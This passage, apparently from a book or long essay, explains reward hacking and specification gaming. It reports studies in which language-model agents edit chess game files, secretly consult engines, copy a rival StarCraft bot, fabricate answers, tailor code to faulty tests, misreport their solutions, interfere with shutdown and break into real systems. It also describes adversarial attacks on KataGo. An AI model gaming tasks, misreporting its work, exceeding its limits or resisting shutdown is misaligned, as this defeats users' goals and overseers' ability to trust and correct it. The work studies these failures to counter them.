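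Comparing policies by their actions may be part of the problem. A driver who always steers slightly further left than usual takes almost the usual action at every moment but soon leaves the road. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare visit counts, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

They measure how much the new policy differs from the base policy with χ² (chi-squared). For each combination of situation and action, they divide the new policy's visit count by the base policy's, subtract 1 and square the result. χ² is the average of these squares, weighted by how often the base policy visits each combination. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically and infinite if the new policy does something the base policy never does.

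Write r for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r.

The proxy reward has one part that is correlated with the true reward and another that is not. An agent can raise its proxy score through the uncorrelated part only by changing which states it visits and which actions it takes, and the χ² term is the most it can gain this way. Any further gain in proxy score must come from an increase in the true reward.

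For example, if r is 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If training raises the proxy by one standard deviation with a χ² of 2.25, the true reward must have improved by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.5)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. With a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The designer can train the agent to maximise the proxy minus the penalty term, which needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

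This would probably have discouraged the boat from circling. Among people trying to finish the race, those who hit more targets may well make better progress, so their score could be a reasonable proxy for progress. People rarely spend an entire game in the lagoon, so a policy that did would have an enormous χ² divergence from human play.

Laidlaw's team tested the penalty in several of Pan's simulations and in training a language model from human feedback. In every case, penalizing differences in visit counts led to better results on the true reward than penalizing differences in actions, which is the standard method for language models. In some simulations, it was hard to find an action penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking but weak enough to allow a worthwhile improvement. Comparing visit counts exactly isn't practical in a large environment, so the researchers trained another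 neural network to estimate the difference, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

The penalty also applies to good strategies that the base policy rarely uses. Professional Go players hardly ever play a move like AlphaGo's move 37, so an agent with human play as its base policy would have been penalized for it. If the base policy is poor, staying close to it has little value.

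*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same definition but trains the agent against the worst case among all rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Both methods need a value for r, the correlation, which a designer could estimate by measuring the true outcome in a small sample of the base policy's behaviour. This is feasible for commuting times but much harder for a goal that nobody has been able to specify.

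## Language models told to win

Every method in the previous section needs someone to turn a goal into a number or to supply many judgments or examples. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, seems to avoid this, because the user can state the goal in ordinary words and the model has learned from a great deal of writing what people usually mean by them. A current language model can explain the difference between playing Tetris and pausing it, which Murphy's program had no way to represent. It can also state the rules of chess and describe what players consider cheating.

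Researchers have found language-model agents winning games by means that most players would reject. These agents can use tools, for example to run commands, as well as write text. Ordinary software, called a harness, runs each command the model writes on a computer and gives the model the output before it writes the next one. Unlike an Atari agent, which can only press buttons, a language-model agent may be able to open the game's files, change them or start another program, so its environment includes far more than the game.

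A language-model agent can also find an exploit much faster than the hide-and-seek agents, which needed hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing because each round of training changed their policies only slightly. A language-model agent usually starts a task with its weights already fixed, and can find a loophole in its first game by reading the files around it and working out what they do. Its literal objective is whatever the prompt asks for, plus any scoring rule the prompt describes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call this kind of exploit deployment-time specification gaming, to separate it from exploits that a model learns while rewards are still changing its weights.

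A language model that breaks a game norm it has learned has either misjudged whether the norm applies to the task or identified that it applies and pursued the score anyway. Clearer instructions should fix the first problem, but the second probably needs different training.

### A chess opponent too strong to beat

The best-known case is a chess study by Palisade Research, an organisation that investigates and campaigns about dangerous AI behaviour. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) gave language models a command line and told them to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human.

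The prompt told the model which command submits a move, and asked it to look around, start a game and play as Black. Longer standing instructions had the model repeatedly record what it had seen, revise its plan, choose a next step and run a command. They also recommended trying straightforward approaches first. A model that simply played chess was almost certain to lose, so the study tested what models do when they can't reach the stated goal in the normal way.

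OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to bypass normal play without further encouragement. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The disputed exploits are editing the stored game, replacing the opponent and getting moves from a chess engine.

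The paper first appeared in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released o3, so its o3 results come from a later version. The percentages in news stories from that February are for an earlier set of models.

### Was it cheating?

Critics of the study object that the prompt more or less permitted what the models did. It instructed them to win rather than just play, gave them wide access to the computer, and invited them to look around. A model that can predict it will lose to Stockfish might reasonably interpret the task as a puzzle in which the chess is a distraction.

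The critics also point out that editing a stored game is often innocent. A programmer may do it to check that an engine resigns when hopelessly behind, or a player may do it to practise finishing off a won position. It is cheating in a tournament because everyone there understands that the result is meant to reflect chess skill. One critic imagined a person locked in a room whose door opens only when someone defeats a chess engine. Few people would call it cheating if the prisoner escaped by editing the game file.

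The authors accept that there is some ambiguity but think the case is much closer to cheating than the critics allow. Nearly all chess games follow a well-known set of rules, and the models know those rules. They also argue that most of the models they tested did not do this in the standard setup, and that more would probably have done it if the prompt had plainly invited it.

The first of these arguments is weak. The rules of chess are the same everywhere, so a model can't use them to determine whether this task is a game of chess or a puzzle that contains one. The comparison between models is better evidence, but it is also inconclusive. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have held back because they followed the norm, or because they were less able to identify another route. Both explanations are consistent with their looking for one after a hint.

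Part of the disagreement is about words. Specification gaming depends on what somebody intended and requires no malice in the program, as the boat in CoastRunners shows. In the chess study, the relevant intention has to be that of an ordinary user, since the researchers themselves wanted to see what would happen. An ordinary user who asks a model to beat a chess engine probably wants a game of chess, so the label fits. "Cheating" also implies that the player knowingly broke a rule, and the study gives much less support for that.

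The difference matters because the paper draws a conclusion about the models as well as the task. It argues that cheating is a concern even if most people would cheat too, because AI systems should be trustworthy. Critics reply that bad instructions can produce many unwanted results, which reveal little about whoever received the instructions. If a gardener clears away a pile of branches that turns out to be an unlabelled sculpture, the owner learns nothing about the gardener, but the owner would learn something if the gardener demolished a freshly painted gazebo. By that comparison, the original chess prompt falls somewhere between the two cases, and the obvious next step was to change the wording and see what happened.

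### One word in the prompt

Dean Valentine's chess experiment on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, used a prompt that was clearer about its purpose. According to echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, which describes the experiment and a smaller one of its own, the prompt told Astra it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra played White against Stockfish and scored only if it won. It could also find and consult a chess engine on the computer, which the prompt did not forbid. Astra consulted an engine in all 10 games, and in 8 of 10 games with a later build of the test.

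In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated the experiment as closely as possible. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then asked what "your ability" meant. Since OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, one could argue that the tools available to it are part of its ability.

To test this, Hoang linked the phrase to a short file that defined a person's own ability as what they can work out for themselves. The file did not mention engines or forbid anything. In five games with this definition, Astra never used the engine and lost all five.

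Hoang then looked for the shortest prompt change that would have the same effect, trying 41 versions three times each and running ten new games with the five most promising.

| Change to the prompt | Games in which Astra used the engine |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20 of 20 |
| "Your ability" becomes "your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
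| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Because the ten games were new, they had a good chance of exposing a version that had done well in its first three only by luck. Ten games still leave a lot of room for error. If Astra used the engine in a quarter of its games with a given prompt, it would still play ten clean games in a row about 6% of the time. But luck can't plausibly explain a fall from 20 out of 20 to 1 out of 10.

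Once the prompt asked Astra to use its own reasoning, it lost nearly every game rather than use the engine, even though the prompt still gave points only for a win. A system that pursued the score regardless of instructions would have kept using the engine. Hoang concludes that the result weakens the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule, but concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves.

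That conclusion is fair, but the experiment can't rule out a less charitable explanation. Astra may have known that the evaluators wanted its own moves, but used an engine because the original wording could be read as allowing it. Clearer wording would remove that reading, so engine use would fall just as it would if Astra had misunderstood. A more direct test would be to ask the model, in several neutral ways, what it thinks the evaluators want, and compare its answers with what it does. One of Palisade's authors suggested something similar during the argument over the original study.

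Astra's silence about the engine doesn't settle the matter either. A player who thought the engine was allowed might not bother to mention it. In one of echohive's games, Astra said during play that it had found a local Stockfish service and would use it to check moves. It then ran 63 searches and won.

echohive, a site that also sells consulting, was testing whether a general appeal to honesty would work. It put a 95-word agreement in front of the task, offering the model honesty and respect and saying nothing about engines. Astra used the engine in 3 of 10 games without the agreement and in none of 10 with it. This is weak evidence. If three of the twenty games were going to involve the engine whatever the prompt said, all three would land in the group without the agreement about one time in ten.

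Valentine's test and echohive's used the same task and, at least in name, the same model, but engine use was 90% in one and 30% (3 out of 10) in the other. echohive ran Astra at medium reasoning through Codex, OpenAI's coding software, which adds its own instructions. Any of these differences could be responsible. A figure such as "Astra cheats 90% of the time" therefore depends on the prompt and harness as well as the model.

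### Knowing the right words in advance

Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, compared a model like this to a genie that grants wishes in a dangerously literal way. An experimenter can try different phrasings of a request to see which one works, but someone using the model for a practical purpose has to know beforehand that it will do what they intend.

This is a strong objection to treating careful wording as the solution. Hoang already knew which exploit to look for and could count how often it occurred, but an ordinary user wouldn't have a list of possible exploits or a hundred attempts to spare. The word "ability" didn't look like a mistake until somebody saw what it led to, just as the height of a red Lego block looked like a fair measure of stacking. Long's objection doesn't show that Astra meant to cheat, but an honest misreading can harm the user as much as a deliberate one.

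Wording that works for one model may also fail with another. In a separate study, Palisade found that some models interfered with a shutdown so they could finish their tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two outside researchers, reported that the interference disappeared when the prompt stated that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others. When Palisade tried the same wording on more models, it did not stop the interference in all of them.

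Misjudging the situation can cause harm outside a game. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models that had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation broke into real systems.

### A borrowed StarCraft bot

The same model was at the centre of another dispute that autumn, in a contest where copying was harder to defend as a reading of the task. In StarSkirmish, language models write programs, or bots, that play the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. Its organiser, Kai McPheeters, set out the rules of its benchmark in September. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a C++ bot that plays the Protoss, one of the game's three species. The model has separate tools for compiling its code, playing practice games and reading a record of how a game went.

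Ten models wrote five bots each. These bots competed against one another, nine strong bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. Every bot played every other bot six times, for a total of more than 11,000 games. McPheeters scaled the scores so that the weakest demonstration bot got 0 and Stardust, the best human-written bot, got 100. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first among the models.

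The incident happened in early October, while spectators were watching bots by Claude and GPT play against Pluto, a bot written by a person. *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Astra struggled all day, then downloaded the code of Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had developed in 2020, and entered it in the contest as its own. McPheeters announced that he was undoing the change to remove the copied code and would then let Astra continue. A few hours later, he reported that the repaired bot could beat top entrants.

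None of the benchmark's three tools would let a model download someone else's program. The live contest presumably gave the models more access, so the incident may have no bearing on the benchmark scores.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) repeats a Kotaku headline that attributes the model's behavior to frustration. All that is known is that Astra's bot was doing badly and Astra replaced it with a better one. An agent trying to raise its win rate would be expected to do this even without frustration.

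McPheeters wants to know how strong a bot a model can write, and the benchmark uses win rate as a proxy for that skill. Entering Stardust, a bot someone else wrote, is a good way to win games, and a perfect copy would by definition score about 100 on the benchmark's scale. But that score would provide no information about how well the model can program.

Programmers reuse published code all the time, and an agent asked for the strongest possible bot might think this was normal practice. That would be a reasonable defence of borrowing a library for finding paths across a map, but it is much less convincing for a complete rival bot, particularly one that the benchmark uses as its standard of comparison. The case is closer to the gazebo than the chess games were, although a single incident doesn't show how often Astra would do the same thing again.

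The model also did not need to copy to do well against other models. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published on 15 October, reports a later round in which Astra finished clearly first among the models but won only 7% of its games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots. Copying Stardust would have improved its results against those bots far more than anything it managed to write in the hour it had. The models that practised most against strong opponents tended to score highest.

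### Eight settings

The chess and StarCraft cases each involve one task and a handful of models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used eight settings, including the data-entry task described earlier, to study how widespread the behaviour is and what makes it more common.

| Setting | The model's task | What counts as gaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the service | Withholding the link more often from an angry customer |
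| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one of which is missing | Making up an answer to the missing task |
| Email assistant | Mark each email as worth reading or not | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Record the day's confirmed sales | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy | Write a program that passes a set of tests | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
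| Coding, hard | The same, with harder problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, known score | Answer a factual question | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
| Multiple choice, two actions | Choose between two actions | Choosing the worse action because it earns more reward |

Two of the settings include a control. A model might hide the email about a rival assistant because it takes the email for advertising. The researchers therefore ran the same test with an email recommending a replacement for the user's Slack assistant, a different product, and counted only the difference between the two rates. If a model hid the first email in 30% of runs and the second in 10%, its rate would be 20%. They treated negative differences as zero, so a model with no bias could still get a small positive rate by chance.

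Grok 4, from xAI, gamed its specifications most often. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least, but both still did it. In one data-entry run, Sonnet 3.7 found that an article was missing, read the program that would check its work, and wrote a summary of the nonexistent article in the right format. Average rates were highest on the easy coding problems, the multiple-choice questions with a known score, and the sales task.

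The sales result comes from running a single prompt 100 times. This gives a precise rate for that prompt, but Hoang's experiment shows how much a rate can shift when one phrase changes. The ranking of the models, averaged over eight quite different settings, is probably more reliable than any single rate.

### What reasoning training adds

In Palisade's tests, only the reasoning models looked for exploits without being prompted, but they differed from the older models in many other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using four pairs of models whose weights are public. In each pair, the developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and coding.

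In all four pairs, the second model gamed its specifications more often than the first. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%. With a 170% increase, a rate of 10% would become 27%. The smallest increase was between two OLMo models, the first of which had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two other reasoning models. The next smallest increase was 56%, between DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

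Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 301% in the settings with coding and by 43% in those without it. One would expect this if models had learned to exploit flawed tests during training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. Anthropic has said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code tailored to particular test cases partly because its training had rewarded doing so.

Greater skill could account for some of the increase. The models without reasoning training struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings, and a model that can't complete the data-entry task can't game it either. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, only the larger networks found the exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian's team could not tell whether the exploits came from training that had directly rewarded them or from a general style of reasoning that makes them more likely. Developers would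 need to know which, because cleaning up the training tasks would help with directly rewarded exploits but might do little about a general style of reasoning.

The researchers also varied how much reasoning a trained model could do before acting. More reasoning should reduce gaming if gaming is a kind of reflex, because the model has a chance to reconsider, but should increase it if the model reasons its way to the exploit.

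The evidence slightly favours the second. All six models tested gamed their specifications more often with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the low budget was 2,480 tokens (short pieces of text) and the high budget was 16,000. The difference was largest for OpenAI's models.

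However, the two Claude models had their highest gaming rates, or tied for the highest, with no reasoning. In the sales task, more reasoning made them less likely to record an invalid sale but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to. Every model had at least one setting in which thinking longer reduced gaming. Users therefore can't rely on either raising or lowering the reasoning budget to prevent exploits.

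### Offering a way out

A model may make up an answer because the prompt gives it no acceptable way to report that the task is impossible. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this in the three settings where the tasks could not be completed honestly. They told the model it could skip a task it couldn't solve or, in the coding settings, enter a command to give up.

This worked very well for data entry, where gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. It worked less well for coding. Across all three settings combined, OpenAI's and xAI's models improved a great deal, while the others stayed the same or got slightly worse. Where the option works, it takes little effort to add, and the person writing the prompt doesn't need to foresee any particular exploit.

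The other remedy was to tell the model not to use the exploit. This lowered the overall rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales task, which suggests that many of the invalid sales came from models that would have followed a clear rule. This supports the critics of the chess study. In the coding tasks, the same kind of instruction made only a modest difference. It is harder to blame ambiguity when a model still satisfies a faulty test after being told not to tailor its code to the tests.

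The researchers acknowledge that these instructions were unrealistically good. The instructions named the exact exploit in each setting, which someone using a model for real work could rarely do. Long's objection to Hoang's prompt search applies here too.

The models in the study are now several generations old. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives provisional figures for newer models from an unfinished benchmark by Goodhart Labs, the group behind Valentine's chess test. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first peralice thought the automatic grader had wrongly marked some of the Fable runs as cheating. But the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences were large enough to matter. In one setting, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from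 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, so a low rate in testing may not carry over to ordinary use.

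## Why opaque learned strategies are hard to predict

A test can mislead because a model behaves differently outside it. There is also a more general argument for expecting surprises from any opaque system that has learned its own strategy. It combines four claims:

1. Nobody can read the policy from the system's parameters.
2. A good score does not reveal how the system earned it.
3. A weaker player cannot predict the moves of a stronger one.
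4. Tests cover few of the situations that will arise.

Predicting what a game-playing system will do can mean predicting its next move, the outcome (whether it wins the game or finishes the race), or the kind of failure to watch for, such as stalling or collecting the same points repeatedly. Being able to predict one of these doesn't mean being able to predict the others. Most chess fans can't guess the world champion's next move, but they would bet on the champion to beat a beginner. There is a good deal of truth in the claim that nobody can know what an opaque system will do in use, but it is vague about which kind of prediction is meant.

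Opacity isn't the only source of surprise either, since Eurisko's fleet surprised experienced players who could read every line of its design.

### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Expected Creative Surprises* that anyone who could predict exactly where a much better chess player would move could play just as well by making those moves. A weaker player must therefore be unsure about some of the moves, but can still be nearly certain that the better player will win.

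A spectator can expect a grandmaster to win without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make. Suppose the spectator assigns accurate probabilities to the grandmaster's possible moves, so that moves given a 20% chance occur 20% of the time. Dice that chose moves with the same probabilities would play much worse than the grandmaster, whose choices depend on features of the position that the spectator has missed. The spectator also knows that the grandmaster picks moves because they lead to a win, but the probabilities leave this out.

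Moves can be hard to predict even when the player is not especially strong. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019) examines positions from games between evenly matched players in which at least ten moves were within a quarter of a pawn of the best. The players chose the best move 17.76% of the time, the second best 13.22%, and a move outside the top ten 24.49%. A statistical model's overall projections were close to these frequencies, but the move it rated most likely was played less than 18% of the time. A forecast can therefore be accurate about frequencies and still poor on individual moves, although these positions are unusually hard to predict because they offer so many reasonable choices.

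AlphaGo's move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, is the usual example of a surprising move by a stronger player. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely play so early. DeepMind estimated that a human player would have chosen the move about once in ten thousand times. Dharna and colleagues write that the move went against centuries of conventional wisdom and led people who study Go to explore new strategies. A spectator who trusted AlphaGo's strength would have correctly predicted that it would win the game, but almost certainly would not have predicted move 37.

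In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) discussed how AlphaGo's games could look even to human players until the machine won. He wrote this after the second game and posted it during the third. After AlphaGo lost the fourth, he added that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated what he had written. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, so betting on it was a good choice in every game, even though the bet would have lost once.

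Some programs are unpredictable by design. In Fog of War chess, players can see only the squares their own pieces occupy or could move to, so it helps to choose some moves at random, much like bluffing in poker. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game better than any human. Obscuro has a small probability of playing an opening that could lose in two moves, so even the weakest opponent has some chance of beating it. Its designers accepted this because they wanted a strategy that does well against any opponent, even a perfect one. Someone who understood the program completely could give only probabilities for such moves, but could still predict that it would win most of its games.

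### When the method matters

Spectators usually don't need to know how a Go program will win, because its objective is to win and any legal way of winning is acceptable. If a program instead pursues a proxy that differs from the intended goal, its method can determine whether that goal is achieved, so people who are unsure what the program will do are also unsure whether they will get the outcome they care about.

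Write P(π) for the value of a policy π on the proxy and G(π) for its value on the intended goal. Knowing that a system is highly skilled tells an observer only that

P(π) ≥ P\* − ε,

where P\* is the highest value that any policy can reach and ε is a small shortfall. The observer can conclude that G(π) is high only if every policy that meets this condition also has a high G. In chess, with winning as both the proxy and the goal, this is automatic.

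The conclusion fails in the boat race CoastRunners. The agent that circled in the lagoon scored about 20% more than a typical human player. If the human score is set at 100, the agent's is about 120, and a hypothetical poor racer's is 60.

| Policy | Score | Finishes the race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race badly | 60 | Yes |
| Race well | 100 | Yes |
| Circle in the lagoon | 120 | No |

Suppose these are the only policies. An observer who knows that the agent will score at least 90 can rule out bad racing but not circling. If the observer knows that it will score at least 110, only circling is left. So the more confident the observer is in the agent's skill, the more confident they should be that it won't finish the race. Someone who assumes that a very good player will win the race would instead become more certain of the wrong answer.

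An observer could avoid this mistake by working out which policy earns the most points, but that requires finding the lagoon, which the OpenAI researchers who trained the agent had not thought of. A program that searches better than its designers may find a high-scoring policy that they can't, and they cannot check a policy they don't know about against the intended goal.

### What a score leaves out

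Trying to infer a system's method from its score usually fails because very different methods can earn the same score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much those methods can differ. Kouremetis ran 22 language models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs.

With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Without those passes, the rate was 26.1%. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates by as much as five times. Earlier audits had found much less cheating, one in 0.3% of the logs and another in 3.4% of the successful runs. They covered different models and used different methods, so the comparison isn't exact, but anyone who relied on those figures could have trusted the pass rates far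 too much.

A record of an agent's actions often shows how it got its score, which the score alone does not. Kouremetis, for example, could see a model searching the web for the answer. Game records are less helpful. A Go record includes every move, but a strong move and a lucky one may look the same, and the record can't show what the program would have done in other positions.

In a small enough game, researchers can check those positions too. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, doing better than strong opponents, from perfect play, choosing a best move in every legal position. It compares agents with exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces from a rectangular bar and try to avoid the poisoned corner. In Chomp, a solver can determine whether a move leaves the opponent in a losing position. An agent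 can have a high win rate and still fail this check, because its games may never reach the positions it plays badly, or its opponents may not exploit its mistakes.

No exact solver exists for full-size Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Developers have to judge a Go program by its results.

### How researchers beat KataGo

If a program wins n test games in a row, its true loss rate is probably below about 3/n, because a program that lost more often would have had less than a 5% chance of such a run. After a thousand straight wins, for example, the rate is probably below about 0.3%. This estimate holds only for opponents like those in the test, because a new opponent may steer the game towards positions that the old ones never reached.

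*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploited weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself, which might be expected to make it hard to trick, because self-play rewards each version for exploiting the other's mistakes. Players had used KataGo as a sparring partner since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had already found these weaknesses.

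The researchers trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to find situations in which a particular system plays badly. They kept KataGo's network fixed and had a new network, starting from random weights, play against it repeatedly. The new network learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used a copy of KataGo's network to estimate how KataGo would reply. It could query that copy in any position but had no access to KataGo's weights. A beginner would lose every game to a superhuman program and learn little, so training started with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to later versions as the adversary improved.

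The first adversary exploited the scoring. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed too early, which let the adversary end the game ahead under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After the researchers changed KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

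They repeated the training against this patched version and got a very different opponent. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. In Go, a player captures connected stones together by occupying every empty point next to them, so losing the whole ring usually decides the game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

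Searching further ahead did not solve the problem. The table shows results against KataGo without the passing patch. A "visit" is one step of the search, so with more visits KataGo examines more continuations.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- |
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures each come from only 50 games. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

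Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, yet it could predict KataGo's replies well enough to beat it because it could run a copy of KataGo's network. This also limits the claim that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one. Anyone with a copy of a fixed program can find out what it would do in a position by trying that position, even if nobody can explain the move. But it is hard to know which of the 10¹⁷² positions to try.

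Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. A person could learn the attack from game records, which shows that it exploits a general weakness rather than depending on one rare sequence of moves.

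KataGo's training rewarded winning at Go, which was what its developer wanted, so its loss was not specification gaming. A system with a correct objective and an excellent record can still fail in a way that a novice could avoid.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it to counter the attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, and it was soon winning 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

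Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. For nine rounds, they alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. They also built a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a long ring.

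New attacks beat all three defences. *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account of the work, supplies the 27% figure in the table.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
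| Nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to recapture one. The adversary arranges the stones so that the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids. KataGo fell for this even though its network received an input marking the moves that the rule forbids.

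The defences partly worked. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could beat the adversary it had just trained against in the great majority of games, provided it searched a little, and it could also beat the earlier adversaries. Some attacks that worked well against a quick search did badly against a deeper one. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. But in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

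When the weakness first became known, a commenter in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that some extra training could fix, or it might have so many errors that a new exploit could always be found. The later results fall between the two. KataGo kept losing to rings that, to a human eye, differed only slightly from the ones it had learned to handle, which suggests that it still lacked a general concept of them. However, nearly all the reliable attacks were variations of the same strategy.

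The transformer also failed, so KataGo's type of network is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither will attack one, and their games will contain few examples of the mistake.

Training against a varied group of opponents should help with this, and newer work partly supports the idea. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) compares agents trained this way with agents trained by a simpler single-player method, then trains a new opponent to exploit each one. Varied training made most of the agents harder to exploit, but the new opponent eventually won more than half its games against all of them.

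*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to look for failures without training an adversary, which takes less computation. A program called MADRID builds a varied collection of game situations in which a trained agent plays badly, and it works with many kinds of agent. This could provide the variety of attacks that Tseng and colleagues wanted, although agents may still fail in situations that nobody has searched for.

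### Reading the network

All of this work tests the network from outside. Other researchers have tried to work out what happens inside it, and they have made more progress than the word "opaque" suggests. They mostly study activations, the numbers that a network's units produce for each position using weights that stay the same after training.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely from self-play. They used a simple test called a probe. For a concept such as which side has more valuable pieces, they looked for weights w that predict its value c from the activations a:

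c ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b.

If the formula also works in positions that the researchers did not use to fit it, the activations contain information about the concept. The researchers fitted such formulas at different layers of the network and different stages of training. They found many concepts that people use to evaluate a position, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

A probe can find information that AlphaZero does not use, so probe results are limited evidence about how it chooses its moves. Probes also find only the concepts that researchers thought to look for.

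Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already have. They compared its activations for lines of play it preferred with those for lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two. They kept directions that another neural network could learn from examples and that seemed to be uncommon in human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried a new set. All four did better on the new set. Four people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas from examples of play, without having names for them.

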